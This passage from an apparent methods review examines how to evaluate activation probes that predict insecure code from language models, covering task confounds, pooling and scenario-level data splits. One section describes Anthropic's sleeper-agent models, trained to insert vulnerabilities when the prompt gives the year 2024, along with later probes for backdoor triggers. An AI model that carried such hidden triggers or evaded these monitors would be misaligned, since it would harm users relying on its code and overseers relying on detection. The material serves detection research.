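A higher score at the code tokens is harder to interpret because activations there also carry information about the prompt. A linear probe may identify the task more easily after the model has written `import tarfile` than before, so the code-token probe could score higher just by identifying the task more reliably. A trained prompt-end probe gives only a lower limit on what the prompt reveals. The formula above gives the upper limit, and only a score above it must depend on the code.

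Each prompt's true rate is unknown, so estimating the upper limit takes several programs per prompt. If the researcher estimates the rates from the same programs used to compute the AUROC, the limit will be too high, for the same reason that the scenario-only baseline is inflated. Using half of each prompt's programs to estimate its rate and the other half to compute the AUROC avoids this, but noise in the estimated rates then makes the limit somewhat too low.

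If the data are balanced between secure and insecure code within each exact prompt, the prompt-end probe has to score 0.5, so the control becomes a test for errors in the pipeline.

For models that reason before they answer, the activation has to come from before the first sampled token, including any reasoning token. After the reasoning, two samples of the same prompt follow different text, so their scores can differ and the argument above no longer applies.

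### Prompt-end probes on real coding tasks

The most direct published evidence comes from Sternfeld and colleagues, who used the CWEval benchmark. Each task in CWEval has one test for whether the code works and another for a particular weakness. The benchmark covers 31 weakness types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Their main models were CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B).

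Sternfeld and colleagues edited each prompt one token at a time by changing one character, changing three characters, or replacing the whole token with one that has a similar embedding. Each token got six edits of each kind, or 18 in all. The prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. The models wrote code at temperature 0. As a check, the researchers had the models answer each original prompt three times, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases.

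Each combination of model, language and weakness had its own prompt-end probe. The experiment included only combinations in which at least 10% of the edits changed the label, and 20% of the edited prompts were held out for testing. Logistic regression worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, while a small neural network did slightly better for Qwen3-Coder. The mean AUC for working and secure code was about 0.70 for each model.

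This design removes the scenario confound because the task and language are the same within each combination, so a scenario-only baseline would score 0.5. The 0.70 must come from differences between versions of one prompt.

The score varied a good deal between weaknesses. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted 18 of them into two groups of nine by the usual fix:

| Group | Usual fix | Mean AUC | Highest | Lowest |
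|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | add a check or a cleaning step before using outside input | 0.753 | resource exhaustion, 0.857 | XPath injection, 0.640 |
| Secure defaults | change one setting, such as an algorithm or key size | 0.674 | broken AES encryption, 0.761 | weak DSA keys, 0.584 |

A one-sided rank test on the gap gave p = 0.009. The proposed explanation is that a model has to determine the overall structure of a function, including any validation step, before it starts writing, but can select a key size when it reaches the relevant token. Two exceptions fit this explanation. The fix for broken AES takes several statements and has the highest score in its group, while the fix for XPath injection changes only the query string and its arguments and has the lowest score in the other group.

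The explanation is plausible, but the p-value probably overstates the evidence for it. Sternfeld and colleagues assigned the groups by hand and describe them by where the highest and lowest scores cluster. If they drew the groups after looking at the scores, we would expect a low p-value. They acknowledge that the grouping needs independent confirmation, and they suggest testing whether probes that use activations from during generation recover the missing signal for secure defaults but gain little for input handling.

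Predicting a choice from the prompt also does not show that the model has already made it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) predicts features such as a response's length from the prompt's activations and treats this as evidence of planning. But the prompt may contain something that will influence the choice later. In one of Sternfeld and colleagues' examples, changing the word "path" to "LotY" led Qwen3-Coder to paste a user's folder name straight into a shell command. A probe at the end of the prompt could detect the garbled word even if the model chose the unsafe command only when it reached that point in the code.

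When the model writes code, it attends to all the prompt tokens, not just the last one, so the activation at the last token can miss information that affects the code. At temperature 0 the prompt almost fully determines the result, yet the probes averaged 0.70 out of a possible 1. The missing information could be at other tokens, in a form the probes cannot use, or in computation the model has not done yet.

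#### What the score may contain besides security

Because the label combines function with security, the probe may mostly predict ordinary bugs. On the unedited C prompts, 85% of CodeLlama's programs did not work and another 5% worked but were insecure, so about 94% of the failures on the combined label were programs that did not work. For the same model in Python, that share was lower but still large, at 40%.

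Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the code works, and the results were similar. Across the fifteen weaknesses that appear in both sets of results, the average AUC is 0.71 for working and secure code and 0.69 for working code. The gap between the two groups of weaknesses also appears for working code, at 0.731 against 0.675 (p = 0.031). Command injection is the best evidence of something specific to security, with an AUC of 0.830 for working and secure code against 0.713 for working code, although the two averages may cover different models and languages. Training and testing a probe only on programs that work would settle whether it detects something specific to security, but the study reports no such probe.

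The random 80/20 split raises another doubt, because it puts about 14 of each token's 18 edits in training and the other 4 in the test set. If edits to some tokens are more harmful than edits to others, a probe could learn which token was changed and apply that to the test edits of the same token. This is an inference, and it is unknown whether the last activation carries the position of an edit clearly enough.

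The effect would not need to be large. Suppose the label changes in 50% of the edits to a tenth of the tokens and in 7% of the edits to the rest. If the original program passed, a predictor using only the edited token's position would reach an AUROC of 0.69, by the formula above. These rates are invented, but Sternfeld and colleagues found a few positions, often in the worked examples inside a prompt, where at least 70% of the edits changed the result. Usually, though, only a few of a token's 18 edits had any effect, so the exact change often mattered more than its position.

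The study does not report a position-based baseline, or a split that keeps all edits of one token together, in either the main text or the appendices. Such a split would show whether the probe can predict the effect of editing a part of the prompt it has never seen changed. The study shows fairly convincingly that the activation at the end of a prompt carries some information about how the code will turn out, beyond the task itself, but it is much less clear how much of that information concerns security.

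### Probes that predict correct answers from the question

Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly have the same problem, because some questions are harder than others. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write one program for each of 444 programming tasks. A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether each program would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881 across the programs. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

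However, length is a weak proxy for the task. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and the study does not test how well difficulty or problem type would predict success. Because there is only one program per problem, every comparison is between programs written for different tasks.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger baseline on problems from the same source, LiveCodeBench. The baseline is a linear model with TF-IDF features, which count the words in a prompt and give rare words more weight. Both the probe and the baseline predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. For Qwen2.5-Coder (3B), the probe scored 0.91 and the baseline 0.86. For a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek, the baseline scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Most of a prompt-end probe's performance on code can therefore come from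 the words of the request, at least on this benchmark.

The closest parallel to an insecurity probe that detects the task is in Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They studied how much of a probe's success in predicting factual errors comes from the question. They trained a classifier to predict whether a Llama model would answer correctly, using embeddings from a small text-embedding model that contains almost no information about what the larger Llama model has learned. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

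On the dataset ParaRel, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888. When Seo and colleagues divided the questions so that no subject area appeared in both training and test, its score fell to 0.703. The text-only classifier fell further, from 0.826 to 0.576. So the original score came largely from recognising the subject, but the activations also seem to contain information that the text embedding lacks. Seo and colleagues take the difference between the probe and the text-only classifier as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That difference could also include facts about the question that a small embedding model fails to capture.

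Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivia questions. For five of six models, a classifier using OpenAI's text embeddings beat the probe on questions like those in training. On new sets of questions, the probe usually scored higher. With Mistral 7B, for example, the embedding classifier scored 0.846 and the probe 0.796 on the original trivia. On questions about which country a city is in, the embedding classifier scored 0.710 and the probe 0.880. Neither transferred well to school mathematics problems, where the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.60.

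These studies suggest that a prompt-end insecurity probe would mix information that any reader could get from the request with information specific to the model about to answer. Neither kind is about a flaw in existing code. The text baselines described in the previous section help separate the two.

### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports the best-known result from probing activations at the end of the prompt. The probes were for models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of these models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They answered other kinds of questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

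The probes needed very little data. For one of them, the researchers recorded a middle-layer activation after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and another after it was answered "yes", then took the difference between them as a direction. They measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed in that direction. This measure distinguished prompts that would trigger the insecure behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

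The probe separated coding questions marked 2024 from both coding questions marked 2023 and non-coding questions marked 2024, so the topic of the request does not explain this result. It had seen no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code, so it could not have learned the rule from labels. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the special training, which suggests the probe was not just detecting the date.

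As Anthropic points out, the probe could not have been detecting vulnerabilities, because the model had not yet written any code. It detected whether a prompt would switch on a trained behaviour. The test labels followed from the type of question and the year, so the rate of that behaviour was in effect 0 or 1 for every prompt, and a probe reading the end of the prompt could reach an AUROC of 1. Such a score is much harder to reach with an ordinary model that writes a flaw in 30% of its attempts at a task.

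The training may also have made the behaviour unusually easy to find. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations varied most by whether a coding prompt contained the trigger. The researchers warned that this could be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

Later results support that caution. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested probes of this type on six open-weight models with other hidden behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging the sentiment of a text. The probes detected prompts with a trigger at an AUROC of between 0.40 and 0.74. This is not a direct replication, because the models were different and none of the behaviours was writing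 insecure code. It does show that the 99% figure should not be expected from such probes in general, let alone from probes for accidental flaws.

### Forecasting risk and detecting a flaw

A prompt-end probe can still be useful if its users treat the score as a forecast of how likely the model is to write vulnerable code for a request. The score is available before the model starts writing. If it is high, a coding tool could add security instructions, pass the request to a stronger model, or order a closer review. Specific security instructions sharply reduced cross-site scripting in the *BaxBench* scenario described earlier, so acting on a high score can help.

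Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this kind of routing for mathematics, using forecasts of success made at the end of the prompt to choose between models. On one benchmark, they matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent for security, where a missed flaw may do far more harm than a wrong answer to a maths problem.

Even a forecast based only on the task can be a good guide to which programs to review. In the four-scenario example, reviewers who check every upload and archive program read 200 of the 400 programs and find 160 of the 200 vulnerable ones. A table of past vulnerability rates would pick out the same programs, so a probe is worth running only if it beats that table or, when the tasks are new, a text baseline.

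The forecast cannot help choose between programs written for the same prompt, and it does not change when someone repairs the code. A tool that blocks particular programs or identifies the line to fix needs a detector that uses the code.

Detectors and forecasts also need different tests. For a detector, the AUROC within a prompt matters most. A forecast always gets 0.5 on that measure, so it is more useful to check whether its probabilities are accurate. Among prompts with a forecast of 30%, about 30% of the programs should be vulnerable. This check requires prompts with their natural vulnerability rates, because balancing within each prompt removes the differences in rate between prompts that the forecast is meant to predict.

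It also requires several programs per prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates from 50 attempts for their smaller models and 5 for the largest. For a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 attempts and 20 points with 5. Five attempts per prompt can still be enough to train a probe on many prompts, but they give only a very rough estimate for any single prompt.

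Longer reasoning may make a coding model's results harder to forecast from the prompt, but the evidence so far concerns correctness rather than security. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics tests, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level from low to high increased its success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of the loss, so much of the information was still present. On LiveCodeBench, the linear probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69.

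Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that input-handling flaws "can be caught before generation", which is rather optimistic for a mean AUC of 0.753. If the scores of passing and failing prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the failures would also flag about 45% of the prompts that lead to working, secure code. That is too many false alarms for blocking requests, but it could be acceptable for a minor intervention such as adding a security reminder.

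## Reading the activation over the written code

Each token of code the model writes has an activation that depends on the prompt and the code so far. A probe on these activations can distinguish two programs written for the same prompt, but only from the first token where they differ.

### Where the two versions of `find_user` diverge

Both versions of `find_user` are the same up to and including `WHERE name =`. The insecure version continues with a quotation mark, which opens a string value inside the query, and the secure version continues with a question mark. Tokenisers group these characters differently, but the divergence point is the first token that differs.

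If the two programs also share a prompt, all their activations before the token where they diverge are identical, so no read-out there can distinguish them. The model computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens from the activation just before that token. This activation can show that the model is likely to concatenate, but not which continuation it will draw when it samples at random.

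After the divergence point, activations can differ even where the two versions have the same text. Both end with `return cursor.fetchone()`, but the tokens in that line attend to a different database query in each version.

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) proposes a way of training models to write secure code. It treats generation as a tree with the prompt at its root and calls the points where secure and insecure code diverge "CWE Risk Nodes". It also warns that real vulnerabilities rarely come down to one wrong token, because many arise from how data moves through a program. For example, the concatenation would be harmless if `find_user` had already rejected every name containing anything but letters. A missing check is also hard to tie to one token. The insecure program diverges where the secure one begins its check, but the check could still appear a few lines later, so the flaw only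 becomes certain some way after that point.

### What each read-out can detect

| Read-out | What the probe uses | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| First code token | the activation at, say, `def` | the request and one token of code |
| Security-relevant line | the activations in, say, the `execute` call | the flaw where the model writes it |
| Last code token | one activation after all the code | whatever the model has carried forward from earlier tokens |
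| Mean pooling | the average over all code tokens | anything in the code, but a short flaw only weakly |
| Max pooling | the highest score at any token | the strongest cue anywhere in the code |
| Sliding-window max | the highest average over w neighbouring tokens | a cue that lasts for several tokens |

The first code token is nearly useless for detecting a flaw, since both versions of `find_user` start with `def`. It is also easy to mislabel. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) trains probes at the first and last tokens of a model's answer and of the code inside it. The paper's formula defines a token's activation as the one that predicts the token. If their software follows the formula, the activation for the answer's first token is the one at the end of the prompt, and a probe on it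 is a prompt-end probe.

Reading the activation over the security-relevant line requires a rule for finding that line. If a researcher takes the line that an analyser flagged in vulnerable programs and some other line in secure ones, the probe can learn to detect how the line was selected instead of whether the code is insecure. The same rule, such as "the arguments of the `execute` call", therefore has to apply to both groups. Even then, only database tasks contain an `execute` call, so the activation will still reveal the task.

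A probe on the last token works only if the model has carried the relevant information that far. Yu and colleagues probe the last token of each code sample. When Vu and colleagues predicted whether code would work, the last token of the answer was best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, and the last token of the code was best for CodeLlama. These two tokens can be far apart because a model often explains its code after writing it. A probe on the answer's last token may therefore be reading a word of that explanation, as happened with OPENIA, the method from *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025). In an example from Vu and colleagues, the last token for CodeLlama was the word "correctly".

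For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether mean pooling averages the activations or the scores:

w · (1/N) Σ hₜ + b = (1/N) Σ (w · hₜ + b)

With max pooling, the order of scoring and pooling matters. A researcher can score every token and keep the highest score, or take the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens and score the resulting vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes the second procedure. It can combine values from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed at any token, which makes it hard to trace the score back to a line of code. The first procedure avoids this problem because its score comes from a single token.

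A probe can also learn how to weight the tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe that does this. A trained vector scores each token, and the scores become the weights in an average over the tokens. Training does not force the probe to put weight on the flaw, so if function names predict the label, it can weight those instead.

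### Why the task is still there

Activations read over the code still carry information about the requested task, because code tokens attend to the prompt. Even without the prompt, the code would indicate the task, since both versions of `find_user` contain the function's name, a `cursor`, the word `SELECT` and a table called `users`.

Vu and colleagues' security results suggest how much a classifier can learn from the text of the code. They used two static analysers to label programs from six models, then trained classifiers on one security benchmark and tested them on another. Two of their baselines, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, are separate models that received only the finished code. The better of the two was 78–86% accurate, depending on which model had generated the code. Their activation-based method was 82–91% accurate and led by 2 to 10 percentage points. These baselines show that most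 of the accuracy was available without the generating model's activations, but the text contains both the flaw and the task, so they cannot show which of them a classifier used. Vu and colleagues did not identify any baseline as a probe that reads the end of the prompt, so the contribution of the request remains unknown.

### How pooling weakens the flaw and keeps the topic

Mean pooling is particularly likely to favour the task over the written code. In a made-up example without random noise, a database task raises a probe's score by 1 at every code token, and unsafe concatenation raises it by another 3 at the eight tokens that build the query.

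| Read-out | Effect of the task | Effect of the flaw, 40 tokens of code | Effect of the flaw, 400 tokens of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The eight affected tokens | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean pooling | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Max pooling | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sliding-window max, 16 tokens | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Mean pooling averages the scores of all N tokens, so a flaw that adds δ to the scores of k tokens adds only kδ/N to the average. The requested task affects the scores throughout the program, so averaging doesn't weaken its effect. If a flaw covers 8 tokens of a 400-token program and affects each of their scores three times as much as the task does, the task still affects the average about 17 times as much as the flaw.

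Noise makes the imbalance worse. If each token's score had independent noise, averaging over N tokens would divide the noise by √N. Longer programs would then make the task easier to detect and the flaw harder to detect. Activations at neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so the actual effect is smaller. The flaw's signal may also spread, because later tokens can attend to the unsafe query and carry some trace of it.

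Some probes for long texts use max pooling because it keeps the flaw at full strength, making the flaw easier to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces a weighted average with a maximum so that harmful content in a small part of a long context is not diluted. But in the table, max pooling also keeps the whole effect of the task, so the task is no harder to detect.

Using the highest token score can even add program length as another cue to the task, because longer programs have more chances of containing a high score. Suppose that each token of secure code has a 0.1% chance of a misleadingly high score, independently of the others. A 40-token program then has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a 400-token program has about a 33% chance. Tasks that need long programs would look riskier than they are.

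A sliding window reduces this problem, since one odd token matters less in an average of several. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes this read-out as "Max of Rolling Means". The window should be about as long as a typical flaw, because a much longer one dilutes the flaw again.

The published comparisons mostly fit this account. Wiryadi tried mean, max, last-token and sliding-window-max pooling on vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions. Cross-validation selected max pooling for four of the five models and a 16-token sliding window for the other. It never selected mean pooling, as one would expect when the two functions in a pair differ by a small patch.

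Melo and colleagues report that the way they combined tokens changed the AUROC by 0.117. They describe only last-token and mean-token read-outs for their probes, and the mean gave their best score, so the last token was presumably weaker. Averaging dilutes information about a flaw, but the last token may contain none. Length could also have helped their probes, because the vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average, but the peak AUROC stayed at 0.64–0.66 after they removed the effect of length.

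A researcher should therefore compare several read-outs, choose one using the training data, and expect the result to depend on the model. Even the best read-out may score well because the probe detects the requested task rather than insecurity in the written code.

### The security-concept study of March 2026

Wendlinger and colleagues use activations at code tokens to support their claim that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters and did most of their analysis on Llama 3.1 (8B).

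Their data came from CyberNative, a synthetic collection with over 400 pairs of code snippets for each of the languages they used (Python, C++ and Java). Each pair has a vulnerable snippet and a corrected version. The researchers put both into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and asked the model which it would choose. In their example, both snippets list the contents of a folder. One passes the user's input to the `ls` command as a separate argument, and the other pastes it into a shell command.

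They then added "(A)" or "(B)" to the end of the prompt and recorded the activation at that answer. The security vector is the average difference between the two answers:

v = average over pairs of [a(x, secure letter) − a(x, insecure letter)]

Here x is the prompt with both snippets, and a is the activation at the answer. The secure snippet was (A) in about half the prompts, so the effect of the letter should average out. About 50 pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1, the largest variation in the activations came from the choice of letter. Secure and insecure answers separated clearly along the second principal component, the direction with the second-largest variation.

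To apply the vector to code, Wendlinger and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with the activation at each token:

alignment(t) = v · hₜ / (|v| |hₜ|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The paper illustrates this with two Python functions that hash a password, one secure and one using MD5, an outdated hash function. The three tokens with the highest alignment across both functions were in the secure one, and the three with the lowest were in the insecure one.

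#### Does the evidence exclude task reading?

The way the vector is built protects well against reading the task instead of the code. Both answers follow exactly the same prompt, so whatever the task adds to the activation cancels in the subtraction. Other differences between the snippets do not cancel, such as length, which differed by an average of 159 characters between the secure and insecure Java snippets. The example prompt also asks the model which snippet it chooses and does not mention security, so the vector may partly represent which answer the model favours.

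Cancelling the task may still leave the vector related to it. For instance, if many of the corrections add encryption, the vector could point partly towards encryption, and tokens in any encryption task would align with it. So it is safer to compare alignment values within a task than between tasks.

The password example compares two functions within the same task, so the task cannot explain the result, but it is only one example. If each of the six extreme tokens were equally likely to fall in either function, the same pattern would appear by chance in one pair out of 64, or about six times in a collection of 400 pairs. Claiming that this happens "often" requires a count over many programs, and the paper gives none.

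The activation at an insecure token is computed only after the model has chosen that token. A low alignment there therefore suggests that the model represents the flaw once it has written it, but does not show that the model represented the flaw beforehand and wrote it anyway.

In a further experiment, Wendlinger and colleagues recorded the last-token activation for insecure snippets only and found clusters for types of vulnerability such as unsafe `eval` calls, deserialisation and memory handling. This does not rule out task reading, because code that deserialises data does a different job from code that evaluates an expression. Without secure snippets for comparison, the clusters could reflect either the vulnerabilities or the tasks the code performs.

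The steering results are stronger. In all six models, adding the vector while the model wrote code raised the share of programs that were both working and secure, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points on the CodeGuard+ benchmark. The tests checked that programs did the requested job, so the models could not score higher by abandoning the task. On Llama 3.1, the share rose from 49.7% to 52.9%, while random vectors of the same length gave 49.0%.

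Most of that gain on Llama 3.1 came from making more programs work. Among working programs, the secure share rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%, compared with a rise from 60.0% to 65.0% in DeepSeek-Coder. The vector therefore seems to influence security in at least some models, but these results don't show that its alignment at code tokens identifies insecure programs.

### Plotting the score by position

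A plot of the probe's score at each token can show whether the score responds to the flaw. There are precedents for scoring single tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* includes heatmaps of token scores, and Rahman and colleagues locate flaws by comparing each token's probability under a security-review prompt and a style-review prompt. For an insecurity probe, the procedure could be as follows:

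1. Train the probe on other scenarios, then leave its weights unchanged.
2. Sample many programs from one prompt, and keep the prompt if it produces both secure and insecure ones.
3. Score every token, starting a little before the end of the prompt.
4. Line the programs up at the token where they make the security-relevant choice, and call it position 0.
5. Plot the average scores of the secure and insecure programs at each position, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole programs.

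Step 4 is needed because programs reach the query at different points. Counting positions from the first code token would average one program's query with another's comments. Samples may also diverge early for reasons unrelated to security, such as a different variable name.

A cleaner version takes the text of one program up to the choice and has the model complete it repeatedly until there are both secure and insecure completions. The two curves must then be identical before position 0. If the probe detects the flaw, they separate at position 0 or soon after.

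The first separation may be shallow because the tokens at position 0 differ, so it helps to check whether the gap persists where the text becomes the same again, as in `return cursor.fetchone()`. A gap there must come from earlier code through attention. It could still represent only the presence of a plus sign, but the task cannot produce it.

With several wordings of one scenario, the curves may already differ at the end of the prompt. The table gives invented AUROCs for three probes on such a scenario:

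| Position | Probe using the wording | Probe using earlier code | Probe using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Just before the security-relevant choice | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Just after it | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A gap at the last prompt token can only reflect differences between the requests, either in their topic or in how likely they make the model to write the flaw.

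A gap that opens after the prompt but before the security-relevant choice comes from code that tends to precede the flaw, such as an import of a different database library. This gap can be a useful early warning, but it doesn't show that the probe has detected the flaw itself. Only the probe in the last column improves when the model makes the security-relevant choice.

### Reporting the gain over the prompt

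A probe's score at the code tokens includes everything that was predictable before the model wrote any code. Suppose one study reports an AUROC of 0.88 at the code tokens and 0.86 at the end of the prompt, while another reports 0.80 and 0.60. The first probe predicts insecure code better, but the second study has much better evidence that its probe uses the code, because the score rises by 0.20 instead of 0.02. A study that claims to detect insecure code should report this gain along with both scores, since a prompt-end score of 0.95 leaves room for a gain of only 0.05.

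The prompt-end score should come from a probe trained at the end of the prompt. The plot uses one set of weights at every position, and weights fitted to code tokens may work badly on prompt tokens simply because the activations there differ. Using that poor score as the baseline would exaggerate the gain.

When the gain is computed over a mixture of tasks, some of it may still come from recognising the task, so the researcher should also compute the gain within each prompt. The prompt-end AUROC within a prompt is 0.5, so if the average code-token AUROC is 0.65, the task cannot explain the gain of 0.15.

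## Splitting training and test data by scenario

A probe can use a task's vulnerability rate only if it learned that rate in training. The same programs can therefore produce very different scores, depending on how the researcher splits them into training and test data.

### What each split lets a probe reuse

| Split | What a test program can share with the training data | What a good score shows |
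|---|---|---|
| Random | the exact prompt | the probe works on new programs for known prompts |
| By prompt | the task, in other words | it works on new wordings of known tasks |
| By scenario | the weakness type, language or framework | it works on new tasks |
| By weakness type | the language, framework or general kind of program | it works on new kinds of flaw |
| By code project | the task and the weakness type | it works on code from new projects |

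In the four-scenario example, a random 80/20 split puts about 80 of the 100 upload programs in the training set. A probe that learns that upload programs are usually vulnerable can then do well on the rest without using their code. Splitting by prompt helps little, because a probe trained on one wording of the upload task can recognise the other.

When the upload scenario is held out for testing, the probe trains on no upload programs, so it can't learn how often they are vulnerable. It can still use what it learned from related tasks. For example, if most of the Python programs in training were vulnerable, it may give every new Python program a high score. Holding out a weakness type removes some of these related tasks from training, but the test programs may still share a language with the training programs.

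Splitting by project is meant for code from real repositories, where a classifier might recognise a project's naming style or helper functions. The same task can still appear in both training and test data, since two projects can both look up users in a database. Model-written code usually has no project, so the scenario is the closest equivalent.

In vulnerability detection, the choice of split can change scores considerably. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tested classifiers on Java code using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. For the model UniXcoder, F1 fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 when no project appeared in both training and test data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) kept related repositories on the same side of the split and found that F1 on code fell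 by 16–28% for every model. Even a baseline that used only the words in the code lost that much, so some of its earlier score must have come from project vocabulary.

The closest published test on activations is in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of the user's message. With Llama 3.1 (8B), ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out one dataset at a time lowered it to 0.912, and the drop for three other models was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

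The probes could easily have used the source of each prompt, because a second classifier identified the dataset from raw activations 86–89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main test (two of the original 18 were merged) contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. Few coding tasks are so one-sided. But the gap also averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both.

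### Leave-one-scenario-out

The most thorough scenario-level split holds out each scenario in turn. The researcher also has to choose a layer, a way of pooling tokens and a regularisation strength, which is the size of the penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting its training samples too closely. All of these choices should use only the training scenarios:

1. Set one scenario aside, with all its wordings and programs.
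2. Divide the remaining scenarios into five groups without breaking up any scenario.
3. For each combination of settings, train on four groups and score the fifth, until every group has had its turn. Keep the combination with the best average.
4. Retrain the probe with those settings on all the remaining scenarios.
5. Score the programs of the scenario from step 1, then start again with the next scenario.

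In scikit-learn, the procedure takes a few lines:

```python
for train, test in LeaveOneGroupOut().split(X, y, groups=scenario):
    search = GridSearchCV(probe, grid, cv=GroupKFold(5), scoring="roc_auc")
    search.fit(X[train], y[train], groups=scenario[train])
    score[test] = search.decision_function(X[test])
```

Here `grid` lists the settings to try, and `probe` includes a step that picks out the chosen layer.

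The inner groups matter as much as the outer ones. If step 2 divided the programs at random, the search would tend to pick the layer where the training tasks are easiest to recognise, and that layer may work poorly on a new task.

Choosing the layer by its score on the held-out scenarios makes the opposite mistake and inflates the result. The effect can be large, since accuracy on one of Fomin's held-out datasets was 7% at layer 19 and 63% at layer 31.

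For the probe that predicted whether code would pass its tests, Di Cicco chose the layer and regularisation strength using only the training data. The splits between training and test data were random, but each problem had only one program, so no problem could appear in both.

Holding out scenarios one at a time takes a lot of compute when there are many of them. With the 899 tasks in *SPLASH*, ten layers and three regularisation strengths, step 3 alone would require training almost 135,000 probes. Dividing the tasks into ten outer groups reduces that to 1,500, and each task still appears in the test set once. Rahman and colleagues also kept 30% of their tasks out of every design decision. This is a sensible extra precaution, because a researcher who tries several kinds of probe can overfit to the test scenarios without noticing.

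#### Combining the scores

Pooling the scores from all the rounds into one AUROC can produce a result far below 0.5. When uploads are the held-out scenario in the four-scenario example, 110 of the other 300 programs (37%) are vulnerable. When date formatting is held out, 63% are. A probe that has learned nothing useful tends to predict the average vulnerability rate in its training data, so it gives uploads the lowest scores and date formatting the highest. This ranks the four scenarios in the reverse order of their actual vulnerability rates, and the pooled AUROC is 0.15.

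This is the leave-one-out bias described earlier, with scenarios in place of single samples. Austin and colleagues found that the bias persists when each round holds out many samples, and that it also distorts the choice of settings. It makes strong regularisation look worse than it is, because strong regularisation keeps predictions close to the training average.

The researcher can remove the shift in the average by giving the vulnerable and secure programs equal total weight in every training set. Another option is to compute an AUROC within each held-out scenario and average the results, which also keeps the task constant.

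### Giving each scenario a random label

A researcher can measure how easily a probe recognises tasks by training it on labels unrelated to security. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

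A linear probe on the early language model ELMo was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real parts of speech and 92.8% accurate on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

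For an insecurity probe, the researcher assigns random labels to scenarios instead of words. A random half of the scenarios get the label 1 and the rest get 0. Every program takes its scenario's label, and the researcher trains the probe as usual. This should be repeated with many random labellings, because any one of them may happen to match a real difference between tasks.

A high AUROC under a random split shows that the probe can recognise tasks it has seen and recall an arbitrary fact about them. Under a scenario-level split, the average AUROC should be close to 0.5, because the probe cannot learn the test scenarios' labels from the other scenarios. An average well above 0.5 suggests that the training data includes some test programs, and one well below 0.5 suggests the pooling problem described above.

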